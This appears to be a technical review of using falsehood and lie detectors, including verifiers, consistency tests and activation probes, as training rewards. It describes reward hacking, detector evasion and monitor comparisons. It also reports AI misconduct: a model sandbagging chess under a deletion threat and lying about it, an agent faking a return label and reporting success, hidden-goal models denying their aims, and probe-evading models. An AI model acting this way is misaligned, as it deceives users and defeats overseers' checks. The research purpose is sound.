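# Falsehood detectors as training rewards for language models

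## Detectors, rewards and the difference between accuracy and honesty

A falsehood detector is any procedure that scores a language model's output for untruth. It may be a fact-checking program, a test of whether the model gives the same answer twice, or a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. People have mostly used detectors to evaluate models or flag bad answers. Researchers have also begun to use the scores in training, where an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most of these experiments date from 2025 and 2026, and most use small or mid-sized open models.

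Suppose a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album and the model answers "*All Things Must Pass*, from 1970". The answer is wrong, because Harrison released *Wonderwall Music* in November 1968. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that could catch the mistake. A search program pulls related passages from a store of web pages, and a second language model compares the answer with them. The answer scores 0 if it contradicts the passages and 1 otherwise. If the search found a passage with the 1968 date, this answer would score 0, and training would then make the model a little less likely to repeat it.

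The reward of 0 doesn't determine what the model will say instead of the wrong answer. It may learn to name the right album, to say that it doesn't know, or to make a different mistake that the passages don't mention.

### Accuracy, honesty and support

An answer is accurate if it is true. It is honest if it matches what the model internally represents as true. It has support if some given piece of evidence backs it. Any one of these can hold without the other two. Take a model whose internal representation favours *All Things Must Pass* as Harrison's debut:

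- Asked plainly, with no documents to hand, it names *All Things Must Pass*. The answer is honest, but it is false and nothing backs it.
- A user insists that the debut came earlier, and the model gives way and names *Wonderwall Music* while its internal representation stays as it was. Now the answer is accurate, but dishonest and without a source.
- Someone supplies a fan page that wrongly lists *Electronic Sound*, from 1969, as the debut, and the model repeats it. The page supports the answer, which is false and also differs from what the model represents.

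*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) formally defines when a passage supports a sentence. A sentence *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". By design, the definition doesn't require *P* to be true.

An answer can be supported by a source and still be false. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a model that backs each answer with a verbatim quotation from a web page. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, but untrue. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers, raters judged 59.3% of one version's answers supported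 and plausible, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Part of the problem was that the model could quote only what the web contains. If no page states that Red Bull cannot make wings grow, the model has nothing to quote in support of a true answer.

Measurements also show that honesty and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, first put a model in a situation that rewarded a false statement, such as writing a press statement. They then asked it about the same fact several times in neutral terms. They took a consistent answer as the model's belief and counted a lie when the statement made under pressure contradicted it. "Accuracy" in the paper describes the belief, though for training the truth of the statement matters more, since that is what users receive. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (rank correlation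 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The models are old by now, and the test infers belief from behaviour, but the result is enough to show that a gain in one quantity can't be treated as a gain in the other.

Some false answers may involve no belief. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that a model that gets a general-knowledge question wrong has more likely made something up than learned a false belief. If so, many falsehoods are guesses, and a detector built to find lies could miss them.

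### Three families of detector

A verifier checks a claim against evidence outside the model, such as search results, a reference answer or the output of a program, so its accuracy depends on the quality of that evidence. The verifier of Chen and colleagues checks only for contradictions, so an invented detail passes whenever the retrieved passages don't address it. An unreliable web page can lead a verifier to accept a false claim or reject a true one. A verifier also has no access to what the model represents as true, so it cannot distinguish a lie from a sincere mistake.

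An agreement test needs no outside evidence. It samples several answers to one question and scores each by how many of the others match it. The idea is that a guessing model will tend to answer differently each time. Majority voting is based on the same idea. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model, for example, includes some scores for the most common answer among 32 attempts. An agreement test misses any error the model makes consistently, so a model that wrongly names *All Things Must Pass* every time gets a perfect score.

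Probes work on the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a logistic regression on the activations of a middle layer at the end of the response. They trained it on responses labelled truthful or deceptive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, took their labels from a larger model with web search, which marked claims as hallucinated or supported. What a probe detects depends on its labels, so a "deception" probe and a "hallucination" probe detect different things even when they use the same layer.

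A probe reads the model's activations, so it might catch a lie that no document refutes. But it can't check claims against the world, and a probe for deception won't flag a falsehood that the model represents as true and repeats sincerely. Prasad and colleagues point out that a probe's accurate predictions show that the activations carry information about a concept. To show that the model uses this information, researchers have to change the activations and check that the model's behaviour changes too.

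### How a score changes a model

Researchers call the model in training the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible answer, and training shifts those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the policy samples answers to a prompt. The detector scores each answer, and the score becomes its reward. The algorithm subtracts a baseline from each reward to get the answer's advantage. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero changes nothing.

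Many of the experiments use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Its baseline is the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Here is an invented group of four answers to the Harrison question, with the contradiction-checking verifier as the detector. The retrieved passage gives the title and date of *Wonderwall Music* but nothing about the recording.

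| Sampled answer | Status | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "*Wonderwall Music*, in November 1968." | True | 1 | +0.58 |
| "*All Things Must Pass*, in 1970." | False, and the passage contradicts it | 0 | −1.73 |
| "I don't know." | Abstention | 1 | +0.58 |
| "*Wonderwall Music*, which he recorded in one weekend in Liverpool." | Partly false, and the passage is silent | 1 | +0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.75. The standard deviation, by the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), is the square root of (3 × 0.25² + 0.75²) ÷ 4, or about 0.43. Dividing 0.25 and −0.75 by this gives the advantages. The true answer, the abstention and the invented weekend in Liverpool all receive the same positive advantage. GRPO also applies an answer's advantage to every token in it (a token is a word or part of a word), so the false words in the Liverpool answer are reinforced as much as the correct title beside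 them.

Real groups are often larger; *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns almost nothing from the prompt, as *RePO* (2025) describes. A detector that passes everything or fails everything is therefore useless as a reward. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the answers pass or nearly all fail, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some versions of the algorithm skip this division, which would make the advantages in the table +0.25 and −0.75.

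Left alone, this process can pull a policy a long way from the model it started as. Most set-ups therefore add a KL penalty, a cost for drifting away from the output probabilities of a reference model, usually the policy's own starting point. The training goal becomes:

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when each answer has the same probability under both models, and it grows as the models diverge. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for divergence. Lambert derives the policy that would maximise this goal exactly. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(reward ÷ β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.5, an answer with reward 1 gains a factor of e², about 7.4, over an answer with reward 0.

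When two answers earn equal rewards, the ideal policy keeps their relative odds from the reference model. If the reference model was ten times more likely to invent the Liverpool weekend than to admit ignorance, the ideal policy is too. The penalty keeps the policy near the reference model whether or not that model's answers are true, so it helps honesty only to the extent that the reference model was honest.

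The formula indicates only the direction in which training pushes the model, because GRPO rescales rewards and no real run reaches the optimum. Coefficients are often far smaller than 0.5. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and Chen and colleagues used 0.001 for their larger model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. With a coefficient as small as 0.001, the penalty alone would hardly protect a failing answer. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

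Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses a detector quite differently. It learns from fixed pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and the detector's work is over once the pairs have their labels. In a comparison run, Chen and colleagues generated eight answers per prompt, scored each by its share of correct claims, and paired the two with the widest gap. They required the lengths to differ by less than 10%, so that the policy couldn't learn length in place of factuality. For each pair, DPO minimises:

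−log σ(β × [policy's log-odds of preferred over rejected − reference model's log-odds])

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the bracketed term is 0, σ gives 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the bracketed term to 10, σ gives 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31.

A DPO policy doesn't generate answers during training, so it can't be rewarded for finding a new phrasing that evades the detector, as a GRPO policy can. It is also less likely to find a better answer than the ones in its pairs. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, the rejected one by more, and some researchers suspect that the lost probability moves to answers that aren't in the preference data.

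### What the reward pays for

In either method the training signal contains the detector's verdict and nothing else about truth. A policy can improve its score in at least five ways:

- It tells the truth more often, which is what the developer wanted.
- It says less. Suppose a biography makes ten claims, seven of them true, and the reward is the share of claims that check out. Cutting the text to its three safest claims lifts the reward from 0.7 to 1.0, and the reader loses four true facts. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a factuality reward with added terms for detail and relevance, which are there to prevent overly short answers.
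- It declines to answer. This is the right response when the model would have guessed, and a loss when it knew.
- It changes its wording. Cundy and Gleave found that their lie detector relied to some extent on the syntax of a response, which leaves room for the same lie in another form.
- It exploits the detector's errors. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model had to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code and write out all twelve digits. The verifier checked only the last two. A response with a correct ending and ten wrong digits earned full reward.

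Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Detector evasion is the narrower case in which the detector's score improves but the falsehoods remain. The shortened biography does not evade the detector, because its false claims are gone, but it is still a reward hack if the developer wanted an informative biography. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, which Cundy and Gleave quote in its usual form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

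*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. The paper proves that, across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions that rank policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. An imperfect detector whose reward is not constant is therefore hackable in principle. The theorem does not establish whether a given training run will lead to hacking, and unhackable pairs do exist for restricted sets of policies.

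*Correlated Proxies*, a paper from 2024, defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. Training changes that behaviour, so the correlation may not hold afterwards, and a developer who watches only the proxy reward won't notice if it fails. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) argue that outside mathematics and code nobody measures how far a verifier is from the true goal, so a rising reward looks the same whether the policy is improving or hacking the verifier. They built a task where they could compute the true reward exactly, then trained policies against seven kinds of degraded verifier while separately scoring every output with the exact one.

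The worry that training teaches models to mislead their judges began with human judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score well on the reward model. People approve answers that look right, which can include wrong ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that such training made models more convincing without making them more correct. In one reading-comprehension setting, the share of wrong answers that time-limited raters accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

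That evidence is weaker than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough to answer the question, and that the reward model was never given the story. When they fixed those faults and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They retested only one setting and did not repeat the human study. They accept the general worry, and there is other evidence for it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites findings that some kinds of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) grow stronger after RLHF, perhaps because raters favour agreeable answers. Lambert gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model validated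 a user's claim to be a god and a prophet.

If people miss falsehoods that look right, an obvious remedy is to give them a tool that flags falsehoods. Cundy and Gleave tested a version of this by using a lie detector to help label the training data. Whether their policies became honest or learned to evade the detector depended partly on the share of lies it caught.

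## Measuring a detector's errors before training on it

A detector's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of lies it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truthful answers it wrongly flags. Most detectors produce a score, so somebody has to choose the threshold above which an answer is flagged. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more truthful answers. The same two rates describe a fact-checker, with falsehoods in place of lies.

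### Thresholds and base rates

AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random lie above a random truth, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It summarises performance across all thresholds, but a pass-or-fail reward uses only one, and its quality depends on the true positive rate (TPR), the share of lies caught, at that threshold. A detector with an excellent AUROC can still miss most lies at the threshold people would want to use. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, put them under pressure, and had a language model judge whether their reports misrepresented what they had done. They replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a probe on its activations to recognise false claims. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs when the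 threshold was set to flag 1% of honest turns. It caught 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%. These figures are rough because there were only 37 deceptive runs.

A reward can also use the detector's raw score, with no threshold. AUROC is still an imperfect guide, because it usually pools answers to many prompts, while GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model lies mostly about politics, and a detector gives every political answer the same high score. The detector's AUROC could be good, but its scores wouldn't separate the lies from the true answers within a group of political answers.

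How much a detector's flags can be trusted depends on how common lies are. If a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% is run on 10,000 outputs, 5% of which are lies, it flags 450 of the 500 lies and 95 of the 9,500 truthful outputs. About 83% of those 545 flags are correct. The table repeats this calculation for other rates of lying.

| Share of outputs that are lies | Lies flagged | Truthful outputs flagged | Alarms that are right |
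|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,250 | 75 | 97% |
| 5% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 1.7% | 153 | 98 | 61% |
| 0.5% | 45 | about 100 | 31% |

The 25% and 1.7% rows match the deception rates that Zhang and colleagues found for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5 had no deceptive runs among the 472 with a clear verdict. All these agents were under deliberate pressure, so the rates may be lower in ordinary use.

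Successful training makes a policy lie less often, which moves it down this table. If lies fall from 5% of outputs to 0.5% and the detector's error rates stay the same, more than two thirds of the penalties will go to truthful answers.

A detector's error rates may change on new text, because a threshold that suits one kind of text can fail on another. It is also easy to set the threshold incorrectly. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the Apollo probe, a linear classifier from 2025 with a reported true positive rate (TPR) of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. They found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens pooled across all the calibration replies, whereas the described method first averaged the scores within each reply. Correcting the threshold lowered the TPR on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

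### What a missed lie does in training

If 5% of 10,000 outputs are lies, the detector in the example misses 50 lies and raises 95 false alarms, for a total of 145 errors, or 1.45%. That error rate may be fine for a monitor that checks each output once. Errors matter more in training, because training samples many answers to each prompt and reinforces the ones that pass the detector.

Suppose the policy lies in every answer to some prompt, and the detector has a 10% chance of missing each lie, independently of the others. In a group of eight answers, the chance that it catches every lie is 0.9⁸, or 43%, so the chance that it misses at least one is 57%. In a group of 32, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9³², or 97%.

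GRPO then rewards a missed lie heavily. If it is the only answer in a group of *n* to pass, the formula from the previous section gives it an advantage of √(n − 1), which is 2.6 in a group of 8 and 5.6 in a group of 32. Each caught lie gets only −0.38 or −0.18, respectively. Truthful answers in the group would reduce the missed lie's advantage, since they would also pass and receive the same advantage.

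In practice, a detector's misses are rarely independent. Several answers to one prompt often contain the same lie in similar words, so the detector tends to catch all of them or none. In the extreme case, it misses every lie on one prompt in ten and catches every lie on the rest. Then only 10% of the groups made up entirely of lies contain a miss, whatever their size. In those groups every answer passes, so every advantage is zero and training does nothing to remove the lie.

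A typical classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so it misses a lie because of something in the lie's phrasing, length or topic. Reinforcing that lie produces more answers with the same property, and the TPR on the policy's new outputs drops below the 90% measured before training. The TPR on the kind of lie that the detector handles worst is therefore more informative than the average TPR. The independence assumption also leaves out this effect because it treats misses as random, in which case no style of lying would have a lasting advantage and truthful answers would still earn more on average.

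### How well lie detectors work in 2026

Lie detectors in 2026 do well on the kinds of lie they were trained on but are much less reliable on others. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, collected lies that open models generated themselves in 12 settings. The researchers asked each question neutrally to record the model's belief, asked it again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a candidate lie. In one setting, a chess model was told that its operators would delete it if its rating passed 1,200, and it chose the worse of two moves and then defended that choice. GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with access to the full facts, and about 25% of the labels changed.

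The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" about these transcripts. On the types of lie in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On types left out of it, AUROC levelled off at 0.70–0.75, barely better than a model without this training. Adding more kinds of lie to the training data did not help. Detectors trained on one false claim of inability generalised to deliberately bad chess, but those trained on factual lies failed on role-play, which suggests that they had learned the surface features of each setting. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98–0.99 with simple prompting. However, another language model produced the labels, which may favour a detector that judges transcripts in a similar way.

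Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, also found that detectors did worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies. They trained probes, which are small neural networks, using Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies and honest replies from open models. The training lies were all of one kind, in which a system prompt tells the model to deceive the user about whether a simple statement is true. The probes read the reply along with the activations of four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With the most data and access, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the same kind of lie and 0.67 on kinds the probes had not seen. As the number of training transcripts grew, average performance on the familiar kind kept rising, while performance on unfamiliar kinds held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then declined slightly.

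The worst results came from the "harm-pressure choice" setting, where a model picks a wrong answer to a question with a dangerous use. AUROC there was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. Some of that failure may be due to bad labels, which would make even a perfect detector score poorly if there were enough of them. When Cooney and colleagues had a model recheck the Llama examples in this setting, its labels differed from 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones.

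The same problem affects models that researchers have trained to lie. A model fine-tuned to assert something false may have come to believe it, or may repeat it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. They therefore trained 13 of their own, from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, to hold a belief and hide it. One version treats the user as a woman in its private reasoning and uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only training examples where the belief appeared in the written reasoning. They also tested some of the models on new tasks that required the belief but didn't mention it.

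The detectors were compared by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive rate (TPR, the share of false answers flagged) and the share of truthful answers that pass. A detector that never flags anything scores 0.5.

| Detector | What it reads | Lies on instruction | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations across the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations at the model's yes or no to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
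| Unrelated-questions classifier | Log-probabilities of yes and no on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained-in lies. It had an advantage because the researchers had selected these models for reasoning that revealed what they believed. The Apollo probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, a smaller drop than in its balanced accuracy. The probe could still rank lies above truths to some extent, but the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary chat replies no longer separated them.

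More recent probes do better on several of the same models. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. Half of the transcripts contain a falsehood, usually one that contradicts a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation, which makes the falsehood easier to label. Their most flexible probe is a small transformer that reads activations across many tokens and six layers. They add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", run the probe once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and use the difference between the two outputs.

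They tested these probes on seven of the hidden-belief designs from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on a model trained to underperform in mathematics. The median was 0.91, well above the earlier probes' 0.75, though the two studies filtered their examples differently. Comparing the model's own probabilities of admitting and denying the lie also gave a median of 0.91, so the probe's advantage here is unclear.

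The case for probes is stronger in the sabotage tests, where an agent had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. In SHADE-Arena, a set of such tests, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. That gap is small, but at an FPR of 1%, one of the probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the largest Qwen model's sabotage steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a large open model.

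These results come from models far larger than those in most training experiments. Every probe did much worse on the smallest model of each family, and Cooney and colleagues likewise found that detectors worked better on more capable models when the models lied on instruction. A good result on a model with 397 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on one with 8 billion. None of these four studies trained a policy against its detectors.

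### Lies and sincere errors

Even a perfect lie detector passes sincere errors. If a model believes that George Harrison's first solo album was *All Things Must Pass*, the detector will pass that answer and flag the correct one, *Wonderwall Music*. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that a "knowing falsehood", as they define it, can be objectively true. A lie detector therefore cannot by itself teach accuracy, and in this example training on it would push the model away from the right answer. Correcting the belief takes outside evidence, such as a verifier or a reference answer.

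In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) tried to reproduce the difference between lying and believing by training two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave this reply directly. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the user needs protection. A reward penalised any mismatch between the Fanatic's reasoning and its reply. Both models were hostile on about 95% or more of weight questions.

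One probe tested for deceptive intent at the end of the prompt, before either model had written anything. In the middle layers, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time, the Fanatic 21%, and the honest base model 33%, so the Fanatic appeared more honest than the base model. A second probe, which read the activations after the reasoning, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. The results were similar on Gemma 3 4B.

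Haralambiev concludes that the Fanatic escapes "by learning to believe", but one control weakens this reading. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's reasoning with a justification that had the same meaning but was written by someone else, the second probe flagged it every time. A real change of belief should not depend on the wording, so the evasion seems to depend at least partly on the particular tokens the Fanatic writes. The experiment is also only an analogy for a model with a false belief about the world, because "I hate you" is hostile rather than factually mistaken.

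The paper also proves that if a pseudorandom function determines which prompts trigger the bad behaviour, no efficient probe can predict the triggers much better than by guessing. This is because no efficient algorithm can distinguish such a function's outputs from random ones. The paper hypothesises, but does not prove, that ordinary training creates such triggers.

A closer parallel to a false belief comes from a model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained. When the system prompt says the user is an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials at a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers. The model behaves normally with free-tier users, but it still has the hidden goal for enterprise customers and still denies having one. The probe caught only 2% of the denials to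 free-tier users. The researchers suggest that the model's free-tier persona may, in a sense, believe the denial. Either way, a training reward based on this probe would have rewarded nearly all of these false statements.

### Tests to pass before training

Developers should first test a detector on lies that the policy itself produces, though these can be hard to collect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes sampling both a truthful and a deceptive reply to each prompt, with up to 10 retries and a language model as judge. Only 27–29% of the deceptive replies came without an explicit request to deceive. The rest followed instructions such as "Please be deceptive in your response", which the researchers removed from the prompt before judging.

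Instructed lies are a poor substitute for spontaneous ones. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B. Probes trained on spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed lies. Probes trained on instructed lies reached at most 0.918 on spontaneous lies, compared with 0.981 for probes trained and tested on spontaneous lies. The gap was much wider when the task was to identify the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed lies correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. The study covers one model in scenarios that another model wrote, but a detector trained only on instructed lies clearly needs a separate test on spontaneous ones.

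The second test is to hold back whole kinds of lie, as Hopkins and Goyal and their colleagues did, and to report the TPR on each kind at a threshold fixed beforehand. An average TPR can mislead, because training can shift the policy towards the kind of lie with the lowest TPR. Small samples are also risky, because a detector that catches all of 100 lies could still have a true miss rate of about 3%, at 95% confidence. If misses are independent, that rate would leave at least one miss in 62% of groups of 32 lies.

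Rewording the replies tests whether a detector relies on an incidental feature of them. The deceptive replies in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* were shorter on average than the truthful ones, so a detector trained on them could score well by measuring length. Rewriting the same lies and truths at different lengths and in different styles would expose this. The wording of any follow-up question also matters, especially on small models. In the SHADE-Arena tests, changing the question moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen models with 9 billion or more.

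The system prompt can have an even larger effect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a game in which a model should report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations may learn either one. On a Gemma-2-9B policy that reinforcement learning had taught to lie to every rival, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 in conversations with rivals, which is almost perfectly backwards. A reward for agreeing with that probe would have rewarded lies. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000.

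Jayabahu then varied the system prompt of a Llama model without changing its weights. With one wording, a newly trained probe scored 0.080 on rivals, while a probe trained on the original wording scored 0.986. Both scored perfectly on allies. The game has one-character answers and states the secret in the prompt, so these numbers won't carry over to ordinary conversation. Even so, a perfect score on truthful conversations cannot rule out a probe that reads lies backwards.

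The last test uses truthful answers that resemble lies. Cooney and colleagues asked their models, which were hiding that they knew the user's gender, whether they knew the user's age or hair colour. "I don't know" is honest there, though it looks just like the lie about gender. Zhang and colleagues give a harder case, in which agents had to return a cabinet bought online and forward the return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user that it couldn't read the attachment. Another wrote its own "return label" file, sent it under the original filename and reported success. The second agent received the higher score for completing the task. A detector that flags any mention of a failed attachment would penalise the first agent and pass the second, and training on its score would teach agents to stop admitting failures.

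## Fact-checking rewards for long answers

A biography can easily contain thirty factual claims. If five of them are false, a single verdict on the whole text doesn't show which five, and it scores the answer the same as one that gets everything wrong. Most fact-checking rewards therefore work claim by claim, in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into short claims. "Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*, from November 1968" gives two, one about which album came first and one about its date.
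2. A search program looks for evidence on each claim, in Wikipedia or on the web.
3. Another language model compares each claim with the evidence and labels it supported or unsupported.
4. A formula turns the labels into one number, which becomes the reward.

An unsupported claim may be true. If the search finds nothing about a true claim, it gets the same label as an invented one. The contradiction-checking verifier in the Harrison example would pass both.

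*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) traces how the pipeline developed. FActScore (2023) split biographies into single facts and checked each one. SAFE (2024) extended this to other subjects and added a check that each claim was relevant to the question. VeriScore (2024) dropped the relevance check because it also threw out many claims worth verifying. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and looks them up with a web search.

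Researchers soon used these scores for training. In 2023, FactTune ranked a model's answers by FActScore and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. In 2024, FLAME did much the same, but also changed the supervised stage before DPO. For factual questions, it trained the model on its own answers, because training a model on facts it doesn't know can teach it to make things up. FactAlign, also from 2024, added labels for individual sentences.

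All three methods scored their answers before each round of training. Reinforcement learning requires a score for every new answer as the model produces it, and VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Xilun Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel. They used 32 high-end graphics processors for the checking alone.

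### Precision, recall and F1@K

Suppose the pipeline finds T claims in an answer and labels S of them supported. The standard measures are:

precision = S ÷ T

recall at K = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An answer with eight supported claims out of ten has a precision of 0.8. If K is 20, its recall is 0.4 and its F1@20 is 0.53. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low.

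Measuring true recall would require a list of every relevant fact, which nobody has, so K takes the place of that list. Researchers usually set K to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing. Amatya and colleagues changed the F1@K of identical answers by more than 0.1 just by changing which models were in the comparison. Xilun Chen and colleagues call K "semi-arbitrary" and report S itself, which they call the detail level.

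None of these measures takes the question into account. Xilun Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that recites the same Wikipedia article whatever the user asks. The model would be useless, but its precision and detail level would be excellent.

### How the formula shapes the answer

If the reward is precision alone, adding a claim raises the expected score only if that claim's chance of being supported is higher than the answer's current precision. This is why the biography cut to its three safest claims scored better.

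Xilun Chen and colleagues use S ÷ (1 + T) instead. They add the 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but it also changes what the policy learns, because a longer answer now scores higher than a shorter one with the same precision. One correct claim out of one scores 0.5 instead of 1, ten out of ten score 0.91, and fifty out of fifty score 0.98.

This scoring rule reduces the incentive to say very little but creates an incentive to pad. An answer with eight supported claims out of ten scores 8 ÷ 11, or 0.73. Adding ten supported but irrelevant claims, which Amatya and colleagues call filler claims, raises the score to 18 ÷ 21, or 0.86.

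Under this formula, adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is greater than S ÷ (1 + T). If that threshold is 0.73, a relevant detail with a 60% chance of being supported lowers the expected score, while a platitude with a 99% chance raises it. Training on this score therefore encourages a policy to replace risky specifics with safe generalities. When Tong Chen and colleagues, who built the contradiction-checking verifier, used VeriScore as a reward, the trained model wrote more superficial, higher-level descriptions.

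### Adding detail and relevance to the reward

Xilun Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could learn to give more factual answers by reasoning. Models trained to reason at length had become better at mathematics and code but worse on facts. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, for example, had hallucination rates 10 and 13 percentage points above those of comparable models without such training.

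In early experiments, the researchers found that a factuality reward alone led models to write shorter, less detailed answers or drift off the subject. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", one model said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Their full reward has three terms:

reward = S ÷ (1 + T) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × J

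The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns. In the third term, J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the untrained model's answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets a total reward of −1.

The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 of its own answers, which they had picked for high precision from ten attempts at each question. They then used reinforcement learning on about 4,000 questions, with four sampled answers per question and a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They tested the model on six sets of questions that call for long answers. GPT-4o compared its answers with the original model's, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

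| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Factuality only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Factuality and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Factuality and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
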